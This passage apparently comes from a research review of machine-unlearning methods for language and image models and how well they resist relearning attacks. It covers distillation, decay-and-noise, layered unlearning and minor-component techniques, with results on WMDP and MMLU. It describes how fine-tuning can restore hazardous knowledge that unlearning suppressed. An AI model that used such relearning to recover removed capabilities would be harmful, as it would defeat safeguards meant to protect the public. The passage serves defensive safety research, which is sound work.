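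A developer doesn't have a model that was never exposed to the unwanted data, so Lee and colleagues used an ordinary method to unlearn the original model. They then trained a student model to match the unlearned model's outputs, a procedure called distillation. Because the student learns only from those outputs, it mostly doesn't inherit what remains hidden in the teacher's weights. With networks of 100 million parameters, the students resisted 500 steps of relearning much better than their teachers, and some came close to the retrained model. Results were worse when the teacher had unlearned badly. In arithmetic, a teacher unlearned with RMU had only 62% accuracy on the retained problems, and its student resisted relearning less than the other students did.

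Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation. If θ is the unlearned model's weights and N a set of random starting weights, the damaged weights are

(1 − α)θ + αβN

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β scales the noise. Larger values of α gave more resistance but needed more distillation to restore the retained skills. The noise mattered much less, and shrinking the weights with no noise at all could also work.

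Shrinking the weights before distillation can help, even though shrinking alone destroys no information. In a linear network, distillation restores the outputs on the retained inputs but leaves the part of the weights outside the span of those inputs at 1 − α of its former size. With α at 0.6, 40% of any trace in that part would remain. Shrinking therefore dilutes the trace, and only starting again from random weights removes it completely.

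At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as a retrained one, using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. It did less well on WMDP, where Lee and colleagues applied a milder version (α = 0.25) to Gemma-2-2B, an already trained model with 2 billion parameters. The resulting model resisted relearning better than models that had undergone ordinary unlearning, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers think the results were weaker because they did too little distillation, using only 0.015% as much text as the original training. They had no retrained Gemma for comparison, so they couldn't measure how much of a trace was left.

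Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, make resistance to relearning an explicit goal. To measure it, they train the unlearned network on the forget set and add up its error over all the passes, after subtracting the lowest error it could reach. A network that relearns quickly gets a low score. In one comparison over 100 passes, a network that had only kept training on the retain set scored 4.3 and the retrained model scored 44.9, which means the retrained model got about 45% of the forgotten images wrong on average over those passes.

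Overshooting also raises the score, just as it slowed relearning in the Hopfield network, so the sensible target is the retrained model's score rather than the highest possible score. In Tran and Woo's experiments, the retrained model usually had the highest score anyway, so this problem was mostly theoretical.

Tran and Woo's method trains on the retain set while slowly replacing the old weights. At each step it multiplies the weights by a number α and adds 1 − α times a fresh set of random starting weights. It can also perform gradient ascent on the forget set. With α at 0.9999, one of their settings, 20,000 steps would reduce the direct contribution of the old weights to about 14%. The fresh random numbers largely cancel out, leaving noise with only about 0.7% of the spread of ordinary starting weights. So although Tran and Woo describe the method as a gradual return to a random starting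 state, in practice it is almost pure weight decay, much like Lee and colleagues' shrinking without noise.

They tested it on image classifiers, including ResNet-50, which has about 25 million weights. In one test, they removed half of the training images from a set with 200 classes. Accuracy on those images fell to 48%, compared with 43% for the retrained model and 60% after ordinary training on the retain set. Accuracy on the retained images was 90%, five points below the retrained model's. The method took 100 passes through the data, compared with 400 for retraining. It also generally delayed relearning more than existing methods that kept comparable accuracy, consistent with the distance prediction.

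That advantage depended on the optimiser used for relearning. Tran and Woo's theory predicts slow relearning when the loss is very steep in some directions and almost flat in others, because this slows plain gradient descent. It slows Adam, the usual optimiser for large models, less because Adam adjusts the step for each weight separately. When Tran and Woo used Adam to retrain the image generator Stable Diffusion, the versions with decay and noise relearned slightly faster than those without. They acknowledge this weakness and have not tested the method on language models, whose training also mostly uses optimisers like Adam.

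### Making suppression harder to reverse

Other methods keep most of the old weights and try to prevent relearning one part of the removed material from restoring the rest. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary unlearning adds a single mechanism that suppresses the whole forget set, so relearning any part switches the mechanism off. They divide the set into parts A, B and C and unlearn in stages. The first stage suppresses A while training the model to keep B and C, the second suppresses A and B while keeping C, and the third suppresses all three.

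This should protect A without relying on the suppression of B or C. In a small classifier that distinguished clusters of points from a background and had only A and B to forget, relearning B restored accuracy on A to 93% after ordinary unlearning but only to 30% after layered unlearning. The protection worked in only one direction, since relearning A restored accuracy on B to 96%, slightly more than after ordinary unlearning.

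Qian and colleagues found the same one-way barrier in Zephyr-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, when they added layers to RMU. Relearning B brought back C but not A, while relearning A helped restore both B and C. A developer would presumably want to put the material that is hardest to obtain in A. The barrier was weaker when the model was retrained on ordinary text about the subject than on multiple-choice questions, with relearning later parts restoring 10 points more of the earlier ones on average.

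The method requires several rounds of unlearning, and the researchers accepted models that had lost up to 10% of their accuracy on retained knowledge. Their comparison of layered and ordinary unlearning shows that layers help, but not how much of a trace they leave. The researchers say the method adds more suppression, and nothing in it requires the model to lose the suppressed information.

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined whether relearning can undo unlearning because of the directions along which unlearning changes a model's activations. They used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first few directions, called the dominant components, accounted for most of the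 variation across the forget set. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Unlearning changed activations less along the minor components, but relearning also reversed less of that change.

Their theory assumes that the weights move only a little and predicts that T steps of relearning reverse a fraction

1 − exp(−cσ²T)

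of the change along a component with variance σ², where c is a constant. If a minor component has a hundredth of the variance of a dominant one, relearning will have reversed only about 2% of its change by the time it has reversed 90% of the dominant one's. Dominant components represent what many texts have in common, so training on some forgotten texts corrects them for all the others. Minor components are more specific to individual texts.

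Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss, so that unlearning acts mainly on the minor ones. They tested this with MLP Breaking, which pushes the outputs of certain layers toward right angles with their original values, and with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the gradients. After unlearning, they trained each model on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%. They chose the two parts so that little about one could be inferred from the other. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions.

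| Method | Before further training | After further training | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking with minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with both | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Targeting minor components had little effect on its own, and most of the improvement came from CIR. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gain from further training, which fell from 17.0 points with CIR to 5.7 with both. Half of that reduction comes from a higher starting score, because CIR alone had pushed accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing. The final score, which is the better measure, fell by 5.6 points. The choice of components seems to matter, since removing the same number of middle-ranking or random directions instead gave final scores of about 37%,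 no better than CIR alone.

General ability fell only slightly further. But without a retrained model to compare against, nobody can tell whether the final score of 31.6% reflects a trace, legitimate inference or skill at multiple-choice tests.

A linear network illustrates both why this approach can work and what it leaves behind. In the earlier example of ten facts whose inputs overlap by 0.6, unlearning lowered every answer by 1, and relearning three facts repaired most of the damage. If unlearning instead raises five answers by 1 and lowers the other five by 1, relearning three at random makes the rest worse, raising their average squared error from 1 to about 1.36. This unlearning has to move the weights four times as far, consistent with the distance prediction. But it destroys nothing, because anyone who knew which answers had gone up and which had gone down could restore them all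 exactly.

### Which results have a retrained model behind them

The relearning tests differ too much to rank the methods by step count, and only some of the tests were also run on a retrained model.

| Method | Network | Further training | Retrained model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 6.9 billion parameters | Up to 10,000 steps | The filtered model itself |
| Masking and deletion | 254 million parameters | 350 steps | Yes |
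| Distillation | 100 million parameters | 500 steps | Yes |
| Decay and noise | Image classifiers | 100 passes | Yes |
| Layered unlearning | 7 billion parameters | Training on some parts, best score counted | No |
| Minor components | 8 billion parameters | Training on 80% of the forget set | No |

For methods that edit a finished model, only tests on small networks have included this control. Researchers could now run it at 6.9 billion parameters, because O'Brien and colleagues have released both their filtered and unfiltered models. This would mean unlearning biology from the unfiltered model, then giving both models the same further training. O'Brien and colleagues have already done this with circuit breaking, which they found much easier to reverse than filtering.
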